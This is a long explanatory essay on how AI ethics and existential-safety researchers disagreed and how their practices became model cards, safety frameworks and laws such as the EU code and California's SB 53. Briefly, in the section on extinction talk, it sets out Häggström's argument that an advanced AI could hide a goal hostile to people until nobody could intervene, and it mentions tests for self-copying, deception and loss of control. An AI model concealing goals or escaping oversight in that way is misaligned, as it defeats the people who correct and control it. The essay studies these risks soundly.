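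The strongest argument against restricted release is that it limits outside audits. Auditors can do some audits through an interface. Buolamwini and Gebru tested products this way for *Gender Shades*, but without access to the training data they could not say for certain why the products failed. Auditors also depend on the company to keep a model available. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a code-writing model used in many published studies, and made an exception for researchers only after they complained.

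Views on restricted release did not divide neatly between the two communities. BigScience's researchers wanted wide access but still banned some uses, and Eckersley, from a group that usually defends openness, co-wrote the malicious-use report and called the GPT-2 experiment useful. As a compromise, Whittlestone and Ovadya proposed that recognised institutions with established procedures decide when to restrict research, so that labs could not use the risk of misuse as a pretext for restricting it. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI still made most of these decisions themselves, though the government intervened in some.

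### Safety measure or trade secret?

Existential-safety researchers have a strong claim to have introduced the current practice of releasing a powerful model in stages, explaining the reasons publicly and studying the effects. Some of the same people were involved in the 2018 report, the GPT-2 announcement and the founding of Anthropic, so it is unusually easy to trace how the proposal became practice. The methods came largely from computer security. By 2019 Google also had a policy of reviewing its research for possible abuse before sharing it, so some restricted release would probably have developed without OpenAI's example.

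Ethics researchers have a stronger claim than existential-safety researchers to have introduced the documents that accompany a release and the licences that let people download a model but ban harmful uses. They had less influence on the bans on harmful uses in companies' API terms, because businesses had long refused to serve customers who broke their rules.

Commercial secrecy explains the most common restriction, which lets customers use a leading model but not obtain a copy. OpenAI released all of GPT-2 after nine months, when it judged the full version added little risk. But it kept GPT-3 on its own servers even after BigScience had publicly released a model of the same size. By then, withholding GPT-3 could do little to stop misuse, while it still protected a product OpenAI was selling.

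## What did the two communities clash over?

Ethics researchers and existential-safety researchers had worked for the same companies for years when their disagreements became a public quarrel in 2023. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on safety, had assumed that the two fields were much the same until he learned that they "despise each other". The mathematician Olle Häggström (2024), who sympathises mainly with the safety side, quotes this remark in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* and thinks it exaggerated, though less so than he would like.

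### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

In May 2023, more than 350 researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton (Goudarzi, 2023). *Nature* soon responded with an editorial, urging people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday "when AI poses risks today".

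According to the editorial, such talk serves the technology companies' agenda and makes it harder to regulate the harms AI already causes. Other critics argue that politicians, journalists and funders have limited time and money, and that spending it on imagined machines leaves less for people harmed by existing software. Bristow and colleagues list several ways a company can gain by warning about extinction. The warning makes its product seem immensely powerful, which appeals to investors and recruits. It also lets the company call for regulation of future systems while avoiding questions about copyright, privacy and low pay today. People who sincerely fear extinction can unintentionally help such a company.

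Häggström replies that the danger is real enough to justify work now. He argues that engineers can probably build machines far better than humans at the skills needed to take control of the world, and may do so soon. Such a machine could have almost any goal, and if that goal conflicted with human interests, the machine would have reason to hide it until nobody could intervene. Nobody has a convincing way to give it goals that are safe for people. *Nature*'s critics do not need to be sure of any of this, on the principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. The title of *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to the editorial, sums up this principle.

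Much of the dispute is about whether existential risk from AI is real. Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, has called it a "ghost story", and if she is right, money spent on preventing it is wasted whether or not it distracts anyone. But somebody who takes both existential risk and present harms seriously could still worry that work on one is crowding out work on the other.

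Häggström found that demands for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from ethics researchers, though he had expected them from both sides. This may be weak evidence about which side is more tolerant, since existential-safety researchers already have the attention of prime ministers and so have less need to complain about who gets it.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction argument on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 participants in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short introduction. Other groups read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the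 *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely it was within ten years and how much it would matter if it happened.

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people, ratings of present harms should have fallen compared with the control group:

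| Rating of present harms | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not measured | +0.12 |
| AI's ability to cause them (1 to 10) | not measured | not measured | +0.14 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, so they corrected their results for the risk of false positives. After the correction, only the rise of 0.18 was statistically significant. The fall of 0.42 narrowly missed significance, and it is the best evidence here for the distraction argument. But the third experiment was larger, and its participants rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. Its results suggest that the true effect on impact lies between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4, so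 a large fall is unlikely.

The paper's title makes a stronger claim than its text, where Hoes and Gilardi say they found no consistent evidence of distraction. Hoes was also careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, went too far in concluding that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Participants in the experiments read five headlines once, which is very different from following the news for a year. The experiments also measured public concern, not how companies, foundations or parliaments divide their budgets and time.

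The evidence about money and political attention is patchier, but ethics researchers had better grounds for complaint about summits than about grants. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded, $1.33 million over three years, more than twice its previous grant. Häggström also cites an analysis that found attention and resources for AI ethics rose substantially in 2023. However, the release of ChatGPT had made every AI-related subject more prominent, and ethics might have gained even more without the talk of extinction. At the British government's AI Safety Summit that November, three of the four discussions about risks dealt with subjects related to catastrophe.

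Warnings of extinction may not be the best way to win support for preventing it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that public concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health, and that years of messages about extinction have not produced a lasting public movement.

### What counts as a safety failure?

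*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al.) defined an accident as a harmful departure from what the designer intended. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared three of the original paper's five problems with real failures and concluded that the list described part of what had gone wrong but left out the organisations involved.

In one of their cases, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. Uber was using public roads to collect data for its self-driving software, so the accident looks like a failure of safe exploration, in which a system causes harm while it is still learning. The software did not recognise a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, and the driver who was there to take over in such cases was looking at her phone. An engineer might conclude that the car needed a better way to cope with an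 inattentive driver.

As a partial safeguard, Uber's managers could already check afterwards how drivers had behaved and speak to inattentive ones, but they rarely did. American accident investigators criticised the company's "inadequate safety culture". Raji and Dobbe call this the official cause, which is slightly wrong, because the investigators named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and blamed the safety culture for Uber's contributing failures. Still, a better algorithm for absent supervisors would not have made managers use a safeguard they were neglecting.

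The case also supports the reply that technical failures need technical study. The investigators found that the software had detected the woman more than five seconds before the crash but kept changing how it classified her. Attentive managers could not have corrected that fault, and engineers need precise terms to study it. Raji and Dobbe did not deny this, but they wanted safety researchers to also study working practices, real incidents and the people affected.

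Their Netflix example is harder to fit into the original list. The company released viewing records for a contest to improve its recommendations, and subscribers sued over the threat to their privacy. Netflix had a reason to accept this side effect, because it gained from better recommendations while its customers bore the risk. In such cases, the designer's intentions are part of the problem, so an algorithm that follows them faithfully does not help.

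The difference persists in the two fields' methods. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects, which safety researchers almost never do. Both fields want AI systems to explain their decisions, but ethics researchers mainly want to hold someone accountable after a failure, while safety researchers want to prevent the failure.

Companies have since adopted part of the broader view. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4 system card discusses people who trust a model too much. Raji and Dobbe examine a fatal Tesla crash in which the driver made the same mistake. But specialists in how people use machines had studied that problem for decades, so it would be wrong to credit this dispute with the change.

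### Should anyone build ever larger models?

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models could be too big. The largest model they listed, Google's Switch-C, had 1.57 trillion parameters, more than 4,600 times as many as Google's 2019 BERT model. They made several largely independent arguments against making models still larger.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) raised the environmental harm of large language models. It cited an estimate that developing a single translation model had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while the average person is responsible for about five tonnes a year. It argued that climate change would hurt people in places such as the Maldives, whose language the new models did not serve. The estimate turned out to be poor. Later in 2021, David Patterson and other Google researchers calculated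 that it was about 88 times too high. Google had an interest in the answer, but its researchers also had better information about the hardware. The question of who is harmed and who benefits does not depend on that figure.

Another argument was about data. GPT-2 had learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and 67% of Reddit's American users were men. For a different dataset, developers discarded every page that contained any of about 400 words, mostly related to sex. This removed pornography, but probably also pages by gay and transgender people writing about their own lives. A dataset can grow so large that nobody can find such problems, which Bender and colleagues called "documentation debt". They wanted developers to budget for documentation from the start and collect only as much data as they could document properly.

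Bender and colleagues also warned that people would mistake fluent text for understanding. A "stochastic parrot" combines words according to how often they occur together, without reference to meaning. They suspected that researchers who pursued high scores with such systems were neglecting better routes to machines that understand language. This suspicion now looks like the weakest of their claims, since successors of these models do a growing share of AI research. But their argument about documentation still holds, because a model can be very useful even if its makers never documented its data.

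Developers kept building larger models and disclosed less about their data. Even the BigScience project, which documented its sources and estimated its emissions, built a model as large as GPT-3.

Existential-safety researchers had their own reasons to fear more powerful models, yet some helped found the companies that built them. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all had founders who worried about advanced AI. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* accuses companies of "safety-washing", in which executives warn of catastrophe and then claim that their own firm is the responsible one and must build advanced AI first. Häggström concedes much of this charge, noting that the heads of all three companies signed the extinction statement and kept racing. He adds that until about 2022 many safety researchers avoided proposing a slowdown for fear of sounding like Luddites.

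The founders reply that somebody would have built these systems anyway, so it is better for careful people to be among the leaders. Google had developed BERT without them, which supports the first half of the argument. But OpenAI's release of ChatGPT pressured Google to launch its own chatbot, so the founders probably sped up the race as well as joining it. By November 2026 this complaint no longer came mainly from ethics researchers, as the Center for AI Safety had organised a public statement accusing Anthropic of much the same thing.

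### The pause letter

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it. The letter cited *Stochastic Parrots*, but four of that paper's writers rejected the letter's view of the danger in a reply, even though they might have been expected to welcome a call to stop building larger models.

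They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as marking synthetic images and text so that people can recognise them. But according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals. Emily Bender had already complained that the letter fed the hype, as Fortune (2023) reported. DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded after leaving Google, published the reply. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* blames present harms on the people and corporations that deploy AI, and asks for regulation to secure transparency, accountability and an end to exploitative working conditions.

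Existential-safety researchers wanted a slowdown because the main danger they saw was a future machine that nobody can control, and a pause would give researchers time to learn how to control it. Ethics researchers were mainly concerned with what companies do with the systems they already have, and a pause in training would leave every biased hiring tool in use. It might also help the companies by suggesting that their products are about to become superhuman.

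Margaret Mitchell raised a more practical objection in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, saying it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". She was right that a pause needs a definition. Frontier safety frameworks later tried to supply one, but they grew out of work on dangerous-capability evaluations rather than in response to Mitchell. She also said the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters, and Reuters noted that Elon Musk's foundation was a major donor.

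No leading developer stopped training in response to the letter. The letter made the idea of a pause much better known, but the public argument that followed was almost entirely about who should define the problem.

### Where the ideas came from

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres took that argument further with the acronym TESCREAL. It stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, a group of overlapping movements that mostly hope technology will transform humanity or greatly improve its future. In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres traced these movements' connections to eugenics and argued that they had inspired the attempt to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). They believe that people who warn about AGI and people who want to build it quickly share the same vision of utopia. Torres expects those who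 warn about AGI to join the race to build it as soon as they think they can control it.

The connections are partly real. Many existential-safety researchers came to the subject through effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and longtermism, which stresses the interests of future generations. Häggström, who has used longtermist arguments himself, admits that the leading companies' behaviour gives Torres's argument some support.

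But an idea's origins cannot show whether it is true. Whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon does not depend on what its testers think about colonising space. Bristow and colleagues also point out that even the critics who use the acronym are unsure how many AI developers hold these beliefs. They suggest separating the general concept of AI safety from particular conceptions of it, so that someone could reject the utopian vision and still support the safety tests.

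Häggström calls the paper "grievance archaeology" and accuses Gebru and Torres of quoting Hinton unfairly. Hinton had said that machines replacing humans was a more serious threat than bias, but added that bias was happening now and needed urgent action. According to Häggström, Gebru and Torres left out the second part. Yet Häggström makes an argument similar to the paper's when he suggests that ethics researchers dismiss extinction because their politics lead them to see every problem as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups. He admits that this is speculative. Even if he is right, it would not show that their views are false, any more than the history of eugenics shows that his are.

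Transformer makes a more useful criticism that doesn't depend on eugenics. Existential-safety researchers often train, work and socialise together, publish outside peer review and depend on the same few donors. One of those donors, Coefficient Giving, has spent more than $205 million on risks from advanced AI since January 2024 and is also Transformer's main funder. Transformer notes that the evaluator METR has staff from both AI companies and the donors' circle, so any blind spot they share could affect what appears in a system card.

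Ethics researchers have faced the opposite charge, that their aims are too broad for anyone to carry out. Bristow and colleagues point out that ethics researchers trace harms to society as a whole but expect developers to address them. Raji and Dobbe's call for wide deliberation that takes account of "power structures" does not specify whom an engineer should consult or when to stop, though the pause letter's threshold was no easier to apply. The charge is still unfair to the field as a whole, because a developer can fill in a model card within an hour and anyone can check whether a company has published error rates for different groups.

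### More than two sides

These disputes do not divide people neatly into two camps. Bristow and colleagues think the deepest disagreement is over how likely AI is to escape human control, but people also disagree about open models, regulation, corporate power and how soon AI will do most jobs. Someone might expect machines to outperform humans within a few years but fear the companies that own them more than the machines themselves. The usual two-camp picture also leaves out security specialists, open-source developers, people in poorer countries and the "accelerationists", who want AI to advance with few restrictions.

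Häggström shows that the alliances can easily change. He sees ethics and safety researchers as natural partners against the accelerationists, while Torres groups safety researchers with the accelerationists. In a televised debate in June 2023, the ethics-minded computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and Yann LeCun, a leading opponent of AI regulation, argued against Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark that AI did not threaten human existence. Bender, quoted by OODA Loop, rejects the popular term "schism" for the quarrel because it implies that the two sides were once a whole.

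Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways in which people handle these tensions. In radical confrontation, they mainly try to discredit the other side. In disengagement, they ignore its arguments. In compartmentalised coexistence, they share a platform but pursue separate agendas, and may mention each other's concerns without acting on them. In critical bridging, they state their disagreements openly and look for problems they can work on together. The episodes fit these categories only roughly:

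| Episode | Closest category | Effect on lab practice |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature*'s editorial and similar complaints | Radical confrontation | No clear effect |
| Raji and Dobbe's paper | Critical bridging | No direct effect known |
| *Stochastic Parrots* | Disengagement, as it hardly discusses existential safety | Google changed its research review, but developers kept building larger models |
| The pause letter | Compartmentalised coexistence | No leading developer paused |
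| The reply to the letter | Radical confrontation, with some agreement | No clear effect |
| The TESCREAL critique | Radical confrontation | No clear effect |

The one documented change to a lab's rules came from a dispute between Google and its researchers, in which existential-safety researchers had no part. After Gebru's and Mitchell's departures, Google said it had made its review of research papers more consistent and transparent.

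Conflict also tends to get more attention than cooperation, which makes the communities look further apart than their research is. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the titles and abstracts of papers year by year and found that the two fields were growing more alike, mostly because safety papers were coming to resemble ethics papers. They warn that this may be partly because researchers in both fields now use the same AI tools to help them write.

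## Where did the two traditions produce shared rules?

Members of both communities began writing guidance together well before the quarrels of 2023, and several of them later helped governments draft rules for AI developers. These rules combine documents like the ones ethics researchers designed with tests like the ones existential-safety researchers proposed. But the binding rules for developers of advanced models contain much less about fairness than the earlier voluntary promises.

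### Guidance before the laws

The Partnership on AI, the company-funded non-profit where Deborah Raji worked on her audit proposal, ran one project close to each tradition. *ABOUT ML* (Raji and Yang, 2019) set out to merge the many proposals for documenting datasets and models into a standard practice. *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (Lindley and Campbell, 2021) addressed the question OpenAI had raised with GPT-2 of how to publish work that could cause harm. It made six recommendations and drew examples from biosecurity and cybersecurity.

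Neither project clearly changed what companies did. Hugging Face spread the model card by building it into its website, and NeurIPS asked authors for impact statements a year before Lindley and Campbell's paper.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, April 2020) had a wider scope. It observed that outsiders could rarely tell whether a company was following its ethical principles, and gave ten recommendations to help developers make "verifiable claims", meaning statements that other people can check against evidence. For example, a company might want proof that its competitors were not cutting corners on safety.

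Brundage and colleagues' report had 59 authors. Ten listed OpenAI as an affiliation, and eight worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford or at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. None had co-written the original papers on datasheets or model cards. The ethics side contributed mainly through its published work. The group suggested that outside auditors could build on datasheets, model cards and the internal audit that Raji and her colleagues had designed.

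Other recommendations came from computer security, such as red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Security companies also pay "bounties" to outsiders who report flaws, and the 2020 report proposed extending these to bias and safety problems. Rumman Chowdhury led a bias bounty contest at Twitter the following year. Existential-safety researchers' fear of a race between developers shows most clearly in the recommendation that labs precisely measure the computing power used in a project, so that others can check their claims about it.

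DeepMind's researchers tried to put both communities' concerns into a single list. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, described 21 risks and marked each as already observed or only anticipated. The 23 authors drew on AI ethics and AI safety, as well as linguistics and the study of race and gender. Their list had six areas:

- discrimination, exclusion and toxic language;
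- leaks of private or sensitive information;
- misinformation;
- malicious uses, such as fraud and code for cyberattacks or weapons;
- harms from chatbots that seem human;
- harms to jobs, equal access and the environment.

Weidinger and colleagues' list left out something each community would have considered important. It excluded dangers that depended on abilities several years away, including superintelligence, and harms from training a model, such as poor working conditions for data labellers. But the list was influential. OpenAI cited it when choosing what to test in GPT-4, and *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of published AI risks, started from a later version because that version was among the most cited.

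Two years later, a DeepMind team proposed a way to test for such risks. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, argued that a test of a model by itself cannot show whether it will do harm. They recommended three kinds of evaluation, which they illustrated with misinformation:

1. **Capability.** Does the model produce false statements?
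2. **Human interaction.** Do people believe them, given who is using the product and how it labels its output?
3. **Systemic impact.** Do the false statements damage public trust, or can news organisations and fact-checkers correct them?

The same questions apply to biological weapons. A model may supply the necessary biology, but a beginner may still fail in the laboratory, and companies that sell DNA may refuse suspicious orders. Weidinger and colleagues thought their approach could coordinate the work of both communities, because present and "extreme" risks increasingly came from the same models at the same time. Iason Gabriel, who also co-wrote Shevlane's proposal for testing extreme risks, was on this team.

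Companies adopted little of this broader approach at first. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 200 evaluations and found that most tested the model in isolation. Few tests covered images or sound, and several social risks had no tests.

### From promises to duties

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to test new models, with outside help, for risks that included biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-copying, and bias and discrimination. They also promised to publish reports on each important model's abilities and limits, including its effects on fairness. The testing commitment covered both self-copying, which existential-safety researchers had tested GPT-4 for the year before, and bias and discrimination, the main concern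 of ethics researchers.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI followed in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the code explains duties under the EU's AI Act, which companies that do not sign must meet in some other way. Separate groups drafted its three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

Nuria Oliver and Rishi Bommasani led the drafting of the transparency chapter, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (2025). Bommasani had helped create Stanford's index of how much AI developers disclose. The chapter includes a form, similar to a model card with parts of a datasheet, that covers the origin of the training data, methods for detecting bias, computing power and energy use. OpenAI had withheld much of this information about GPT-4. The public does not see the completed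 form. Businesses that build on the model receive some of the information automatically, and regulators receive information only on request, according to the Commission's *Model Documentation Form*. The AI Act separately requires a public summary of the training data.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to the most advanced models. Its drafters include Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, who both co-wrote the 2020 report, and Anka Reuel, who led the study of how little developers report about social harms. Companies that sign must write a safety framework and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model's risks before selling it. They must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

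California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill the year before and appointed a working group, whose report Raji, Reuel and Bommasani co-wrote with others. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the new bill as an attempt to carry out the group's recommendations. Labour organisations, AI safety groups and Anthropic supported it. To satisfy opponents, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

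*California SB 53* (2025), available in full from AGORA, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. Recruitment software that unfairly rejects tens of thousands of people would not meet this definition.

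The table compares the main duties with earlier practices:

| Duty | White House (2023) | EU code (2025) | California's SB 53 (2025) | Closest earlier practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the model and its uses | Public report | Form for business customers and regulators | Public report | Model card |
| Describe the training data | None | Mostly for regulators, on request | None | Datasheet |
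| Examine fairness | In both tests and public reports | Describe methods for detecting bias in data, but no set test of the model | None | Disaggregated evaluation |
| Test for severe dangers | Weapons, cyberattacks and self-copying, among others | Four named dangers, and any others the company identifies | Explain the approach and summarise the results | Dangerous-capability evaluation |
| Set limits and safeguards | No thresholds | Framework for the AI Office | Public framework | Frontier safety framework |
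| Review decisions internally | None | Senior managers oversee risks | Review risks before release or extensive internal use | Internal audit |
| Involve outsiders | Outside testers and rewards for reporting flaws | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | Disclose how far outsiders took part | Third-party audit |
| Report incidents | Share information about risks | Within days for the most serious | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Aviation and computer security |

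New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, so it too descends from the scaling policy that METR proposed. It also requires disclosures and incident reports. The original version was closer to a rival model of regulation, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to change it. Unlike California's law, the final version lets a new office in the state's financial regulator write further rules.

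Fairness is missing from these state laws partly because legislators address it in other laws. The law firm Fisher Phillips points out that most state AI laws concern bias, discrimination or consumer deception, and that New York's focus on catastrophe is unusual.

### Whom do the rules credit?

The laws barely mention the researchers behind these practices. California's legislators evidently knew of model cards, because they let developers meet the reporting duty by publishing the information in "a system card or model card". But in the law's opening findings, they credit the major AI companies with making safety frameworks an industry best practice and do not mention METR. The EU's transparency chapter refers to the articles of the AI Act that its measures help companies follow.

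NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, described datasheets, model cards and system cards in *AI System Disclosures* (2024) and named their inventors. It noted that developers often cite Margaret Mitchell's paper as the model for their own cards. It also complained that the cards varied too much to compare, and reported wide support for common standards.

The people involved are better evidence of the 2020 report's influence than the legal texts are. Bengio and Anderljung worked on the report and then on the EU code, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who also co-wrote the report, now chairs the scientific panel that advises on the AI Act. Several of the report's recommendations also resemble later rules. California requires developers to report incidents and plans a public computing cluster for researchers, and the White House commitments included bounties. These ideas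 had other supporters too, so the resemblance does not prove that lawmakers took them from the report. Its main proposal, outside auditing, has had less success, although Illinois now requires the kind of audit that California dropped.

### What is in force?

By early December 2026 the rules had reached different stages:

| Rules | Status | Who can enforce them |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | Voluntary | Nobody |
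| EU rules for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025 and enforceable since 2 August 2026 | The AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | The state's attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The attorney general, with rules from the financial regulator |

The EU has the strongest powers. It can inspect a model, restrict its sale, and fine the developer €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. In California, the same company would owe at most $1 million for each violation. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*).

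Using these powers requires staff, and *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 people. The AI Office sent its first formal questions to developers on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

In November the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how the companies had changed their practices in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also summarised an open letter in which civil-society groups and researchers urged the EU to go further and use evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. They complained that the strictest duties still depended on what developers said about themselves, a problem Brundage and colleagues had tried to solve in 2020.

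It is unclear whether California's attorney general has sued any company under SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that in December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered too burdensome.

### Combined in one duty or kept apart?

The transparency report required by California law connects ideas from both traditions. In it, a large developer must state a model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them, as Mitchell and her colleagues had proposed. The developer must also summarise its tests for catastrophic risks and disclose how far outsiders took part in them. Someone deciding whether to use the model can then read about its purpose and its dangers together.

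However, the ethics researchers shaped the form of this report more than its content. A developer can comply with the law without publishing any error rates for women, disabled people or speakers of a minority language. The voluntary White House commitments had covered both dangerous abilities and fairness in one report, so they combined the two communities' concerns more fully than the law did.

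European law covers severe risks and fundamental rights through separate duties. Suppose a bank builds a credit-scoring tool on a general-purpose model. If that model is advanced, its developer must send the AI Office a report on severe risks before selling it. From 2 December 2027, the bank must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before using the tool, setting out whom it might harm and what the bank will do about it, and send the results to a different regulator.

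If the tool treats some applicants unfairly because of how the model was trained, the bank may be unable to find out why. The developer has the necessary access, but its report may concentrate on weapons and loss of control. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* includes risks to fundamental rights in its list of risks that developers may have to consider. Regulators might use this to connect the two duties, but the code does not name discrimination as one of the four dangers that every signatory must examine.

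Companies can also sign the code's chapters separately. In 2025 xAI signed the chapter on safety and security but not those on transparency and copyright, though it still had to meet the legal duties behind them. It could therefore endorse the chapter closest to existential-safety research without endorsing the one closest to ethics research.

The EU addressed some ethics concerns before catastrophic risks. Since February 2025 it has banned several uses of AI that ethics researchers and civil-liberties groups had criticised for years. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists them, including social scoring, untargeted collection of face photographs, and software that reads emotions at work or school. These bans took effect before the rules for general-purpose models, but lawmakers postponed many of the detailed rules on hiring, credit and education from August 2026 to December 2027.

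### Attempts to join the communities

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI tries to bring both communities together. It held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, where Bo and colleagues recruited most of their survey participants. So far the association has done more to help researchers meet and study one another than to change companies' rules. The EU code and SB 53 were already being drafted when the conference took place.

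*Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety*, from the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, describes an earlier workshop at Stanford that produced a more specific argument for cooperation. Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT used safety researchers' own mathematics to argue that excluding people from the design of AI is a technical mistake as well as an injustice. A system that pursues a simplified goal tends to sacrifice whatever its designers left out of that goal, and designers who consult only people like themselves are more likely to leave out something that matters to everyone else.

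Anthropic had tried a version of this idea. Deep Ganguli, one of its researchers, told the workshop that members of the public had helped write a "constitution", a set of principles the company used to train a model. That model did modestly better on tests of bias than one trained on principles that researchers had written. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI cautioned that researchers still did not know how to interpret the results of such training, and that biases from a model's earlier training might survive it.

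## How should the credit be divided?

Legislators wrote practices from both communities into law in 2025 and 2026, mostly without naming the researchers who devised them. Credit for lab norms could reasonably go to ethics researchers, existential-safety researchers, both, or mainly other people. The choice depends partly on the evidence and partly on what "credit" means.

### Ethics researchers supplied the forms

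AI companies still arrange much of what they disclose under headings that Margaret Mitchell and her colleagues wrote for the model card in 2018, and other researchers still reuse them. *What You Prompt is What You Get* (2026) proposes a "prompt card" to describe the instructions that a developer gives a language model. It keeps six of the model card's nine sections, including intended use and ethical considerations, and adds four, such as data security. Liang and colleagues list software from Hugging Face, Salesforce and TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning toolkit, for making model cards. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), model cards are now widely used, mainly by the organisations that make models.

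A standard form also makes an omission visible. In spring 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a kind of document that did not exist before 2018, and Fortune (2025) treated its absence as news. A Google spokesperson replied that the company had tested the model and that a card was "forthcoming". Google evidently felt it had to explain itself, which is good evidence that publishing a card was a norm.

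However, the format now serves only part of its original purpose. Mitchell and colleagues wanted a card to help both engineers and people a model had harmed. Google's web page *Model Cards* describes today's cards as "technical artifacts designed for developers", though it adds that regulators and users may also find them useful.

### Existential-safety researchers tied tests to decisions

A company can complete a model card honestly and then release the model whatever the results, and it is hard to find a case in which an embarrassing section delayed a release. A capability threshold, by contrast, commits the company in advance to act on certain results. Anthropic built better classifiers to meet the requirements of its third safety level, and OpenAI paused work on Astra in 2026 when it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability.

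Google adopted the same kind of test. A later, expanded version of its first Gemini report, *Gemini* (2023), describes dangerous-capability evaluations as an "early warning system" and cites the 2023 paper by Toby Shevlane and colleagues that proposed them. Google tested whether its models could hack, deceive people, help with weapons or acquire resources by themselves, and found that they were not close to succeeding at most of the tasks needed to spread on their own.

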